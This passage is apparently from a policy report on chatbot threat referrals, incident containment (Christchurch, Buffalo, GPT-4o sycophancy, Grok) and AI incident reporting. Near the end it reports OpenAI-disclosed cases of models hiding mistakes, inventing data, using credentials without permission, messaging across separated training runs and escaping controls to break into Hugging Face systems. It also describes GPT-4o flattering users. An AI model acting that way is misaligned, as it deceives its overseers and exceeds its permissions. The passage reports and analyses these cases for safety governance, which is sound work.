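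The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), an online safety bill the government introduced in June, would require a regulated chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure somebody. The chatbot would also have to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The same duty would apply to suicidal thoughts and self-harm. But because the duty begins when a user expresses an intention, it might not cover someone who repeatedly describes shootings without saying they plan to commit one.

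The bill doesn't require a company to call the police. The company would have to give a new regulator its criteria for doing so, "if any", along with the number of referrals, the agencies it notified and the circumstances of each case. That would reveal far more than companies publish now, although the bill doesn't list what the police found among the referral details. Another clause lets the government add measures for these emergencies by regulation, which could perhaps include mandatory referrals.

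In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), law professor Michael Geist criticised the government for leaving dozens of important issues to later regulations. Parliament can still change the bill. On 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that the committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year.

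### What 200 referrals can tell us

The Wall Street Journal has put OpenAI's earlier referrals at about 15 to 30 a year. The company made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would make over 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier number. The relaxed criteria probably explain part of the increase. Better detection and more users may explain some of the rest, and the two counts may not cover the same kinds of cases.

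The count is a poor measure of how well OpenAI identifies dangerous people. Suppose 1,000 ChatGPT users were seriously planning violence in that quarter. If 150 of 200 referrals concerned those people, precision would be 75% and recall 15%. If only 20 did, precision would be 10% and recall 2%. OpenAI would publish the same total in both cases.

OpenAI has claimed that its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo notes that the company did not name the countries or agencies involved or distinguish threats against particular people from broader plots, and that it supported the claim with links to two news reports. One concerned a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other described the arrest of a farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil. The authorities alleged that his ChatGPT conversations from a two-month period included plans to murder his son, who was eight, and to attack the police.

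OpenAI had passed information about the farmer to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. They must have arrested him around 20 June, so the referral was probably not one of the 200 that OpenAI made from July to September.

The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the investigators lacked evidence they needed. The replies could show that he was using ChatGPT to write a story, that ChatGPT had tried to talk him out of a real plan, or that ChatGPT had introduced the violence itself. The referral may have rescued a child, but the case is too uncertain to count as proof that referrals work.

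Arrests would be a poor measure of success, because the police might prevent an attack without arresting anyone, by visiting somebody or removing a gun, and they might also arrest an innocent person. OpenAI could learn more by asking the police whether they found a credible threat, found none, could not identify the user or never investigated. Even partial answers would help it estimate its precision. To estimate recall, it would also have to check a sample of the serious cases it had decided not to refer.

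Police sometimes approach the company first. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026. In the previous six months, it received 10 and disclosed data in only one case, according to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. OpenAI now appears to alert the authorities far more often than they send it emergency requests.

A comparison with Anthropic is not possible because it publishes no total for cases in which the company itself contacted the police about a user who might hurt somebody. It does publish how many accounts it bans and how many child abuse reports it makes, and it reports separately on governments' requests for data.

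### Platforms' duties to report threats

Social platforms have faced the same decision for years, and European law requires them to report some cases. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act covers crimes that threaten a person's life or safety, including crimes that somebody is likely to commit. A hosting service that suspects such a crime must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities and provide all the relevant information it has. This is a lower threshold than OpenAI's, because suspicion is enough and the danger does not have to be imminent. The article applies to services that store information for their users, and it's unclear how far that covers a private conversation with a chatbot.

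American law gives companies more choice. A federal statute allows but does not oblige providers to disclose the contents of a user's communications if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure.

A legal duty also achieves little if the company does not act on the warnings it receives. In May 2022, an 18-year-old killed 19 children and two teachers at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. He had spent much of the spring on Yubo, a French app where teenagers chat and livestream, and several users later told reporters that he had threatened girls on it with rape and murder. One young woman in Ontario told CNN that she had reported him in April for threatening to attack her school, and that he came back after a temporary ban. A Texas legislative committee found that nobody had reported his online behaviour to the police.

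In the Uvalde case, other people on Yubo saw the threats and could have called the police themselves. In the Tumbler Ridge case, nobody outside OpenAI could see Van Rootselaar's conversations, so the police could learn of her threats only from the company or through something she did elsewhere.

### How child abuse reports overloaded the system

The longest record of mass reporting comes from child protection. American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know about it, but doesn't require them to search for it. NCMEC, which passes the reports to the police, received about 36 million in 2023.

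*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), by the Stanford researchers Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues, is based largely on interviews with police officers and with staff at NCMEC and the platforms. Officers said they received far more reports than they could investigate and had trouble deciding which to open first. Two reports could look almost identical even though one would lead to a child in danger and the other to nothing. Many reports lacked basic information about the suspect, and some concerned images that people had shared as tasteless jokes.

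Some of these problems come from how companies fill in the form. If a platform doesn't state that an employee viewed the file, NCMEC and the police may need a warrant to open it because of constitutional limits on searches, which can delay an investigation. An AI provider reporting a threat could cause a similar delay by sending one alarming message without the rest of the conversation or any information that helps the police locate the user.

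AI has added to the volume of reports. NCMEC received about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. In 2025 it received more than a million, and Bloomberg reported that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse material in data it collected for training AI models. Amazon did not say where the material came from, so NCMEC could do nothing with those reports. Because the total combines these reports with reports about people who used AI to make new images, it does not show how quickly that kind of abuse is growing.

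An AI provider's reports are easier to interpret when the provider breaks them down. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026.

| How Anthropic found the case, or what it concerned | Reports | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of known images, found by hash matching | 12,614 | 84% |
| New material, found by a classifier | 2,018 | 13% |
| Grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child | 193 | 1% |
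| Not explained by the three published categories | 254 | 2% |

OpenAI made about eight times as many reports in the same period. The difference could reflect how many users each service has, what kinds of images it handles or how thoroughly each company searches, so it doesn't show which company has the worse problem.

Anthropic's 193 cases of grooming, trafficking and imminent risk are the closest to a referral about violence. A file that matches a known image is strong evidence that the user possessed illegal material, but a conversation about a child or a planned attack needs interpretation and gives the police a much weaker case to start with. A system that can barely handle millions of matched images would do even worse with large numbers of ambiguous conversations.

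### Self-harm needs a different response

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months. They allege in their complaint that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

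If the complaint's figures are correct, detection worked but the response failed. A system that scores each message separately may treat 377 flags as 377 small problems. Many of the flags could be false, as flags for rare harms usually are, but that many from one teenager's account should have sent the case to a person. A company can count each user's flags over time and start a human review when the total reaches a set limit, even if no single message would trigger one.

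OpenAI published its policy on the day the Raines sued. The company said it might tell the police about an imminent threat to others but would not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for people's privacy.

Companies have good reasons to treat threats against others differently from suicide risk. A person who threatens others may have to be stopped against their will, while a suicidal person usually needs care. A police visit can frighten someone in crisis, and in the United States officers have sometimes shot the person they came to help. People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it will call the police. But a company that rules out calling the police still has to decide who else could help.

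OpenAI has since added other people to contact. Parents can link their account to their teenager's, and OpenAI may alert them by email, text message or phone notification if its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Parents learn only what they need to keep the child safe and cannot read the conversations. In April 2026, the company announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact who would receive a notice when the user might need support. That option protects privacy better than a referral, since the user chooses the person in advance.

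These notices work only for people who have set them up. A teenager can use an account that no parent has linked, and for some teenagers a parent is the cause of the distress, so reviewers need the freedom to choose another route. OpenAI's one exception to its policy on the police is that it might call them if a teenager's life were in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. This exception makes sense because the danger of a police visit is easier to justify when nobody else can get there in time.

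### The case against calling the police more often

Civil liberties groups and privacy lawyers have several strong objections to AI providers reporting more users, even though more reporting seems obviously right after an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge.

Police referrals also produce many false alarms when the harm is rare. In the example with 500 million users and 1,000 people planning violence, suppose OpenAI lowered its threshold until it caught 600 of the planners and wrongly reported one in every 50,000 other users. It would report about 10,000 innocent people to the police, and fewer than 6% of its referrals would be correct. Suppose a stricter rule caught 150 planners and reported 50 innocent people. The lower threshold would report about 22 more innocent people than the stricter rule for each additional planner caught.

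Whether that is acceptable depends heavily on what the police do next. Many people would accept 22 quiet conversations with an officer to find one potential killer, but far fewer would accept 22 armed raids, or 22 detentions as long as the Brazilian farmer's. A company can't control how the police respond, and in some countries the police may be more dangerous than the user.

A referral can also get around the usual limits on state power. Police often need a court's permission to read somebody's private conversations, but a company can volunteer the same conversations without it. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece republished by a Canadian civil liberties organisation, warns that the bill's unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue would turn chatbot companies into intermediaries between users and the police.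 The warning is plausible even though the bill contains no duty to refer, because a company that faces punishment for missing a threat, but not for reporting an innocent person, will report too many people. The government's legal review lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect (Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026)).

Fear of being reported would also change what users write. Someone troubled by violent thoughts might stop discussing them with a system trained to calm people and direct them to help. A person with a real plan might switch to a model that runs on a home computer, where no company can see the conversation. Lowering the threshold for reporting might therefore catch fewer dangerous people than calculated.

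Giansante wants Parliament to set a legal duty for AI companies to report, comparable to those that banks and health professionals already have. Banks must report transactions that look like money laundering, and health professionals have duties to report patients who pose a serious threat. Giansante argues that society does not let these institutions choose their own thresholds because mistakes can be catastrophic and an institution that faces no penalty for staying silent will tend to do so. AI companies face no comparable legal duty, and Giansante does not regard voluntary promises like those in OpenAI's letter as a substitute.

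The comparison with banks also supports the critics. American banks file millions of suspicious activity reports a year, partly because failing to file is riskier for them than filing too often. Stanford researchers found the same problem of too many reports in child protection. Health professionals are a better model. A psychiatrist usually knows the patient and can ask another question before deciding, whereas an OpenAI reviewer has a transcript and perhaps no way to tell whether the user is writing a novel or planning a killing.

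In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a psychiatrist examined a man for his defence lawyer and learned that he planned to kidnap and kill women. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed the psychiatrist to disclose the danger, despite the strong protection for communications between lawyers and clients. It asked whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the risk was of serious injury or death, and whether the danger was imminent. To count as imminent, the threat had to create a sense of urgency, but the violence itself could be some way off.

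That reading would let an AI provider such as OpenAI report a convincing plan with no date, while still protecting a user who merely writes about violence. It also weakens the privacy objection in cases like Tumbler Ridge, where employees had already read the conversations and considered them serious enough for a ban. Keeping the conversations from the police protected the user from an investigation but did not protect the people she might hurt.

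Companies also have options between doing nothing and calling the police. After the shooting, Canadian officials and OpenAI reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should be told. These experts could review a case without the user's name and ask for more context before anyone identified the user. They would need to work quickly and be independent of both the company and the police.

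### A usable escalation rule

A reviewer needs a rule that is easy to apply to an unclear case, even late on a Friday. The table shows one possible rule. Its deadlines are judgement calls, because there is no good evidence for particular numbers of hours.

| What the reviewer sees | Who decides | Deadline | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence in fiction, news or history, with no sign of a real plan | Reviewer | Normal queue | Close the case |
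| Repeated violent scenarios with a possible link to a real person, place or weapon | Threat specialist | Same day | Investigate further |
| A believable plan to kill or seriously injure people, with or without a date | Named manager on duty | Four hours | Refer, unless the manager records a reason not to |
| Signs that the attack may happen within hours | Named manager on duty, or the reviewer if the manager doesn't answer | 15 minutes | Refer immediately |

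The criteria deliberately don't require the user to name a target, a means and a time. Those details make a threat more credible, but someone planning an attack may not give all of them. The case of the man who asked ChatGPT about his former business partner would have gone to a threat specialist when he asked about a particular lock after asking about the partner's office. His message that it ends tonight would have moved the case to the last row.

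The company can afford to send more cases to specialists. In the earlier example with a billion exchanges a day, 18,550 flags passed the second filter. If reviewers escalated one in 100 of them and each case took a specialist an hour, the company would need about 23 specialists at work each day. The police would see only the small share of cases that a manager considered credible.

If the specialist has not decided by the end of the day, the case should pass automatically to the manager, because difficult cases will otherwise wait while people discuss them. The record should include the manager's name, the evidence they saw and the reason for the decision. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the public still does not know who made the final decision against a referral or what that person had read.

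The record should also include any dissent. If a reviewer or a behavioural expert believes that the company should call the police and the manager disagrees, a second manager should look at the case before the deadline. The company can later compare these disputes with what happened. If the dissenters were often right, the threshold is too high or the managers are applying it badly. The company also has to protect employees who object, because otherwise they may be afraid to put their dissent on record.

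When staff refer a case to the police, they should send both sides of the relevant conversation, explain what is fact and what is the reviewer's interpretation, and later ask what the investigation found. If they decide not to refer a case, they should set a date to review it. Whenever the criteria change, they should also reopen earlier cases, starting with the most serious bans, because an account that didn't meet the old criteria may meet the new ones.

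When a company bans a user for violence, it should search for other accounts, because the person can still come back. If it finds a returning user, reviewers should see the old and new conversations together. Each might fall below the threshold on its own, but together they might show that the user has had the same target in mind for months. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would get better at detecting repeat offenders and focus on those who pose the highest risk. The search should have limits, because the company must keep information about people it may have banned by mistake. It could delete the file after a fixed period if no new account or threat appears, and immediately if the user wins an appeal.

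## What should happen when a harmful failure spreads faster than routine review?

The company should first limit the spread with a measure it can easily undo, then look for the cause. Routine review judges items one at a time, and some failures produce thousands of harmful items before a reviewer has finished reading the first. An incident is an event that causes or nearly causes serious harm and needs more than routine review. Platforms learned how to respond to incidents mainly from videos of mass shootings. AI providers have one advantage, because they control the model that produces the harm and can change it for everyone at once. Even so, they took between 16 hours and 16 days to contain the problem in three well-known cases.

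### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) and *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen) give Facebook's account of its response.

| Time from the start of the broadcast | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 17 minutes | Fewer than 200 views and no user reports |
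| 17 minutes | The broadcast ended, but the recording stayed up |
| 29 minutes | A user reported the video for the first time |
| Later | New Zealand police contacted Facebook, which removed the video within minutes, after about 4,000 views |
| First 24 hours | Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies during upload and removed about 300,000 that people had already posted |

At least 95% of the views of the original Christchurch video came after the broadcast had ended, so a faster response to the first report could have prevented some of them. Facebook had a fast queue for reports about live videos, but it included recently live videos only if users reported them for suicide. The people who reported the video chose other reasons, so their reports went through slower procedures.

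Facebook's software did not detect the video either. Rosen said there were too few such videos to train a classifier on. A more sensitive classifier might have flagged thousands of livestreamed video games, and reviewers could have missed a real attack among them. Some people suggested delaying every live broadcast, as television stations sometimes do. Facebook rejected the idea because the platform carried millions of broadcasts a day and a delay would also have held up users' reports.

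By the time Facebook knew about the video, a user of the forum 8chan had already posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site, so removing the original could no longer stop the video from spreading. Over the next day, people tried to upload about 17 copies a second to Facebook, counting only those the company caught. Reviewing the 300,000 that got past the upload filter would have taken 1,500 reviewers a full day at 200 decisions each.

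Facebook used hash matching to find copies of the original video, but heavily altered versions got through. Some people edited the video to get it past the filter. Others got past it by accident when they filmed a television with a phone or recorded a computer screen. Websites also re-edited the footage to attract traffic. Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct variants, and it began matching the soundtrack to catch copies whose picture had changed too much to match.

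The company also simplified its rules for the emergency. It banned the footage even in news reports and in posts that condemned the attack, so neither software nor reviewers had to work out why somebody had shared it. The ban inevitably removed some legitimate journalism, but it made a quick response much easier.

The published figures suggest that, of the copies Facebook found, it blocked about 80% before anyone could see them. The figures leave out the copies it never found and the number of views for the 300,000 that briefly appeared. One copy on a popular page could have reached more people than thousands of others.

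### Did shared hashes work better in Buffalo?

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. By the time of the Christchurch attack, its members shared a database of hashes, and Facebook added hashes of more than 800 versions of the attack video. Each company could then search its own service for the same footage without exchanging the videos, but the members had no agreed way to alert one another to an emergency.

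The *Content Incident Protocol* describes the procedure GIFCT developed after the Christchurch attack. It applies when an attacker or accomplice has filmed a real attack, the footage shows murder or attempted murder, and the footage is spreading on members' services or seems certain to. GIFCT's board then activates the protocol. Members add hashes of the footage to the database, and GIFCT keeps members and the affected governments informed. Once uploads have clearly fallen, GIFCT ends the protocol and reviews how everyone performed. GIFCT rehearsed the procedure with police and governments in The Hague and Wellington in 2019, and it lists nine activations from October 2019 to May 2025.

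The third was for Buffalo, New York, where a gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket on 14 May 2022 and broadcast the attack on Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming service. According to the Counter Extremism Project's *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online*, Twitch cut off the broadcast within two minutes of the violence starting. That was much faster than in Christchurch, where the whole attack on the first mosque went out live and the recording was still up 12 minutes later.

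The response to the copies was less impressive. ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, dates the start of the shooting to 2:30 p.m., and GIFCT activated the protocol at 4:52 p.m. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022) says members were already sharing information by then. They added hashes for about 870 distinct items (roughly 740 images and 130 videos) before the protocol ended the next evening.

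Those hashes could not stop people from posting links. The video was available on file-hosting sites outside GIFCT, which then had only 18 members, according to Global News. GIFCT had planned to add web addresses and PDF files to the database, which would have covered such links and the attacker's manifesto, but neither addition was ready. Tech Policy Press found that users had shared one link to the video on Facebook more than 12,000 times before the company removed it.

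Services with access to the hashes also failed to remove all the footage. HSToday reported that ADL researchers could still find it after five days on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, which all had access, as well as on Reddit, Telegram, Bitchute and Gab. A member can have the hash for one version and still miss the next. Nobody published a figure for Buffalo comparable to Facebook's 80%, so we can't tell how much of the footage the shared database stopped. The 870 items measure only how many versions people made.

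The delay of more than two hours was partly due to the protocol, which requires evidence that the footage is spreading or soon will. GIFCT could have opened the database as soon as Twitch confirmed that the broadcast was real. If the footage had not spread, sharing hashes that early would mostly have wasted some staff time, because each member decides under its own rules what to do with a match.

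### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of what happened.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. None of the tests that decided whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the good results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

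OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched the first reactions over the weekend and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which reduced the worst of the behaviour. On Monday they started returning users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports that Altman wrote on 29 April that all free users had the old version back and that paying users would follow.

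OpenAI acted quickly once it recognised the problem, but it was slow to see flattery as a safety issue. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and an agreeable tone sounds harmless. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. There is no actual count of people harmed, but if the update had pushed even one in 100,000 users into a bad decision, it would have harmed 5,000 people. A New York Times article about people sent "spiraling" by conversations with a chatbot later prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the incident.

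The repair took longer than the rollback because several changes had combined to cause the fault. In one of them, OpenAI trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the ratings weakened another part of the training that had limited flattery. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a release, even if the evidence was hard to quantify.

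Newer detection methods might not have caught this fault any sooner. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI can use reasoning models to find unexpected failures from users' responses. This should work well when a model annoys people, but a flattering model pleases many of the people it misleads, so their reactions may look like success.

A company can avoid that weakness by checking a random sample of conversations, regardless of what users thought of them. If a new version behaves badly in one conversation in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one example. A language model could read that many within minutes, while the update is still limited to a small group. For a fault that appears in one conversation in 100,000, the same chance would require a sample of 300,000. Whoever checks the sample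 also has to know what counts as bad behaviour, and OpenAI had written no test for flattery.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed some of the software around the model. By the next morning, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled Grok's replies on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the change.

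xAI says its staff noticed the posts that morning, so they left Grok running for at least three more hours while they investigated. They did not need to know the cause to see that a chatbot should stop praising Hitler in public. Microsoft had faced a similar decision in 2016, when users provoked its chatbot Tay into racist posts on Twitter, and withdrew it less than a day after its release.

Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported that, on the evening of 8 July, xAI announced it was deleting the posts and had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok published it. Three days later xAI apologised and, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), explained that the change had accidentally added old instructions to the ones Grok normally received. Staff removed instructions one by one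 to see which mattered and identified three, which told Grok not to fear offending people who were "politically correct", to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. As a result, Grok joined in when a user posted something hateful.

xAI deleted the instructions, tested Grok again on the threads that had set it off and published the new system prompt. The explanation is detailed and plausible, but it may be incomplete. xAI wrote that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. On 12 July, however, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt and blamed "garbage" in the underlying model, as Maginative reported.

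Grok had already failed in a similar way in May 2025, when it engaged in Holocaust denial and brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and published the prompt, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Publishing the prompt let outsiders read the official instructions, but it could not protect Grok from instructions that a different piece of software added later. A change to ordinary code can alter a chatbot's behaviour as much as a new model does, so it needs the same tests before release.

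### Grok's sexualised images

The third case was harder to excuse because Grok was doing what users asked. In late December 2025, X made it easy to edit any picture on the site with Grok. Users began asking it to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, or roughly 190 a minute. It estimated that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, which is large enough for a good estimate of the total. Nobody can tell from the finished images alone how many of the people in them were real or had agreed to the picture.

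The failure was easy to detect, since the images were public and many of the victims complained. On 9 January, X restricted Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make the images, but X was now charging for the ability to make them. On 14 January, 16 days after the start of the count, X announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. At Grok's earlier pace, each day of delay would have added about 270,000 images, close to the number of copies of the Christchurch video that got past Facebook's upload filter in a day.

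xAI had shown in the July incident that it could switch off a feature within hours. In January it kept the feature running and restricted it in stages, but the restrictions did not fully work. Reuters reported in February that its journalists had still obtained sexualised images in most of their tests, even after telling Grok that the person had not consented.

Governments acted at different speeds. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on the weekend of 10 January and restored access within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act two weeks later. A formal investigation can lead to a large fine and lasting changes, but it is too slow to contain an incident. The national blocks put pressure on X within days, though they also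 cut off everyone who used Grok for other purposes.

### Containment tools and their costs

Before any of these incidents, O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed a framework for such cases in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), in which a company prepares a response, watches for trouble, carries out the response, and then repairs the model and learns from what happened. They also described responses between doing nothing and shutting a model down, such as limiting how often people can use it, removing a capability or blocking certain users. They warned that a company can correct a model only if it controls access to it, since it cannot take back copies that people have downloaded.

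| Tool | When it works best | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier model | A new version has caused the fault | Users lose improvements, and products built on the new version may stop working |
| Change the system prompt | The fault is one of tone or emphasis | The fix may be partial and may create new faults |
| Disable a feature | One function causes most of the harm | Everyone who uses it properly loses it too |
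| Restrict accounts | A small group is misusing the model | Some innocent users lose access, and offenders can open new accounts |
| Shut down the whole service | The danger is severe and nobody knows its source | Customers may depend on it for essential work |

Changing the system prompt is usually the fastest of these. OpenAI did this to reduce the harm while it prepared a more reliable fix. But the Grok case shows how much damage a few lines of instructions can do, so even an emergency change needs a quick test. Returning to an earlier model is more dependable because the company already knows how that model behaves. The company must still have the earlier version ready to run, with enough computers to serve all its users, and that version must not have the same fault. Going back won't help with a newly discovered weakness that all the company's models share.

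Restricting accounts suits a case where a few hundred people have found a way around a model's safeguards. It would have been useless against the GPT-4o update, which misled people who had done nothing wrong. X's paywall restricted accounts by whether people paid, which has little to do with whether they would misuse the tool.

Turning off an AI agent carries an extra risk, because the agent may be halfway through a task. If a company disables an agent that is moving a customer's files, some files could be left in the old place and some in the new. Letting the agent finish or undo its current step would be safer, unless that step is causing the harm.

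Containment should come before diagnosis, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an update causes one harmful answer in 10,000 on a service with a billion exchanges a day. That is about 4,200 harmful answers an hour, or 100,000 if staff spend a day looking for the cause before they act. If they return to the old model after an hour and the alarm proves false, users go without a slightly better version for a day or two.

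The person on duty should therefore be able to undo an update or disable a feature without senior management's permission, while a complete shutdown can require a second person's approval. The company should agree beforehand what triggers each measure, as GIFCT did with its four conditions, and practise the rollback before an emergency. OpenAI's rollback took 24 hours, and a rehearsal might have revealed why and made it faster.

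None of these tools removes what the model has already produced. xAI had to delete Grok's posts separately, and people may have saved the sexualised images. Advice from the flattering version of GPT-4o stayed in users' chat histories after the rollback. When a fault could have affected users' decisions about health, money or relationships, the provider should tell them which of their conversations used the faulty version.

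### How quickly must a company report an incident?

Reporting deadlines are meant to help regulators check the company's response and warn others. They aren't meant to contain the incident, and the worst of it may be over by the time a report arrives. The main rules set very different deadlines.

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency office; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
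| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay | European Commission's AI Office |
| EU code of practice, which companies can choose to sign | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office |
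| | A death | 10 days | AI Office |
| | Other serious harm, for instance to health or fundamental rights | 15 days | AI Office |
| OpenAI's voluntary targets, set in September 2026 | Model misalignment that is ready to disclose | 6 business days | The public |
| | Misalignment that needs a minor investigation | 12 business days | The public |
| | Misalignment that needs a larger investigation | No fixed limit | The public |

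The definitions of a reportable incident matter at least as much as the reporting deadlines. SB 53 mainly covers catastrophic risks, which Fortune (2026) describes as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law's list of critical safety incidents also includes loss of control of a model that results in death or injury. The GPT-4o update and Grok's antisemitic posts would probably not have qualified, however many people saw them. The sexualised images might have counted in the EU as serious harm to fundamental rights. Even then, a company that noticed the problem on 29 December could have waited to report it until 13 January, the day before X announced its main restriction.

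Some incidents don't clearly fit the categories that have reporting deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes one in which OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki. The EU code, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but the incident was not clearly either. The article also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks without disclosing it.

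OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026. Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developers' intentions or safety goals. OpenAI also released six cases that day, all found during training or evaluation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026). In some, models hid mistakes or invented data. In others, they used credentials without permission, put files on the public internet or exchanged messages between training runs that were supposed to be separate.

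These cases are closer to near misses than to the incidents at Christchurch or on X, but they are still worth reporting because a model that hides its mistakes in training might also hide them when working for a customer. OpenAI had already had a much more serious case that summer, when models it was testing escaped their controls and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A company's incident plan therefore has to cover unreleased models.

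Under OpenAI's new framework, any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety staff decide how much investigation it needs. Employees who think the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if they are overruled (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). This protection is useful, but the final decision stays inside the company. The slowest disclosure track has no fixed time limit and will generally cover complex cases that involve outsiders, so the public may wait longest to learn about cases that affect people outside the company. OpenAI can publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, and it should do so routinely in those cases.

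The new targets also depend on how soon someone notices the problem. Fried and Sabin report that the earliest of the six cases dated from October, about eleven months before OpenAI published it, but OpenAI says it observed all six within the previous six months. Both can be true if staff discovered the October case long after it happened. A deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the delay before discovery, so reports should state both when the behaviour began and when the company found it.

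OpenAI does not think voluntary targets are enough. A week before it published them, it called for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A common rule would help most with deciding what to report. At present, a provider that discloses six embarrassing cases looks worse than a competitor that discloses none, even if the competitor has not looked for any.

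## What do transparency reports show, and what do they hide?

Transparency reports show how much content a company acted on, and sometimes how much harmful content people still saw. They usually leave out how much harmful content the company missed, and some of the most impressive figures can improve while moderation gets worse. Laws have forced platforms to publish more, but outsiders still can't easily check or compare the figures. AI providers have only begun to report on harm in their services, and they mostly choose which figures to publish.

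### Three common figures

Most platforms' reports rely on the number of removals, the proactive rate and prevalence. The table gives Facebook's figures for two kinds of content, from *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (Rosen, 2021).

| | Removals | Proactive rate | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and incitement | 13.6 million | 96.7% | 0.04–0.05% |
| Bullying and harassment | 9.2 million | 59.4% | 0.14–0.15% |

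A removal count means little without the total number of posts that break the rules. The 13.6 million removals for violence and incitement could be nearly all the threats on Facebook or a small fraction of them. The count also rises when people post more threats or when a company deletes more harmless posts. Facebook knowingly deleted some harmless posts because it removed possible threats even when it couldn't tell whether the writer was joking.

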